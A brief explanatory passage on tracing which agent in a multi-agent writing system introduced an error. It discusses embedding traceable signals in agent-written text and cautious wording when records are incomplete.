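*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes improving the last case by building traceable signals into the text as agents write it, so that an investigator can later identify which agent wrote what. The signals must be in place before the error happens, and knowing which agent wrote a sentence would still not reveal which document that agent had read.

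If the records are incomplete, an investigator should say that the memo "supports the wrong answer and was available to researcher 2", not that it caused the error. The company should still correct the memo before another agent finds it, because it is false whether or not it misled this team.
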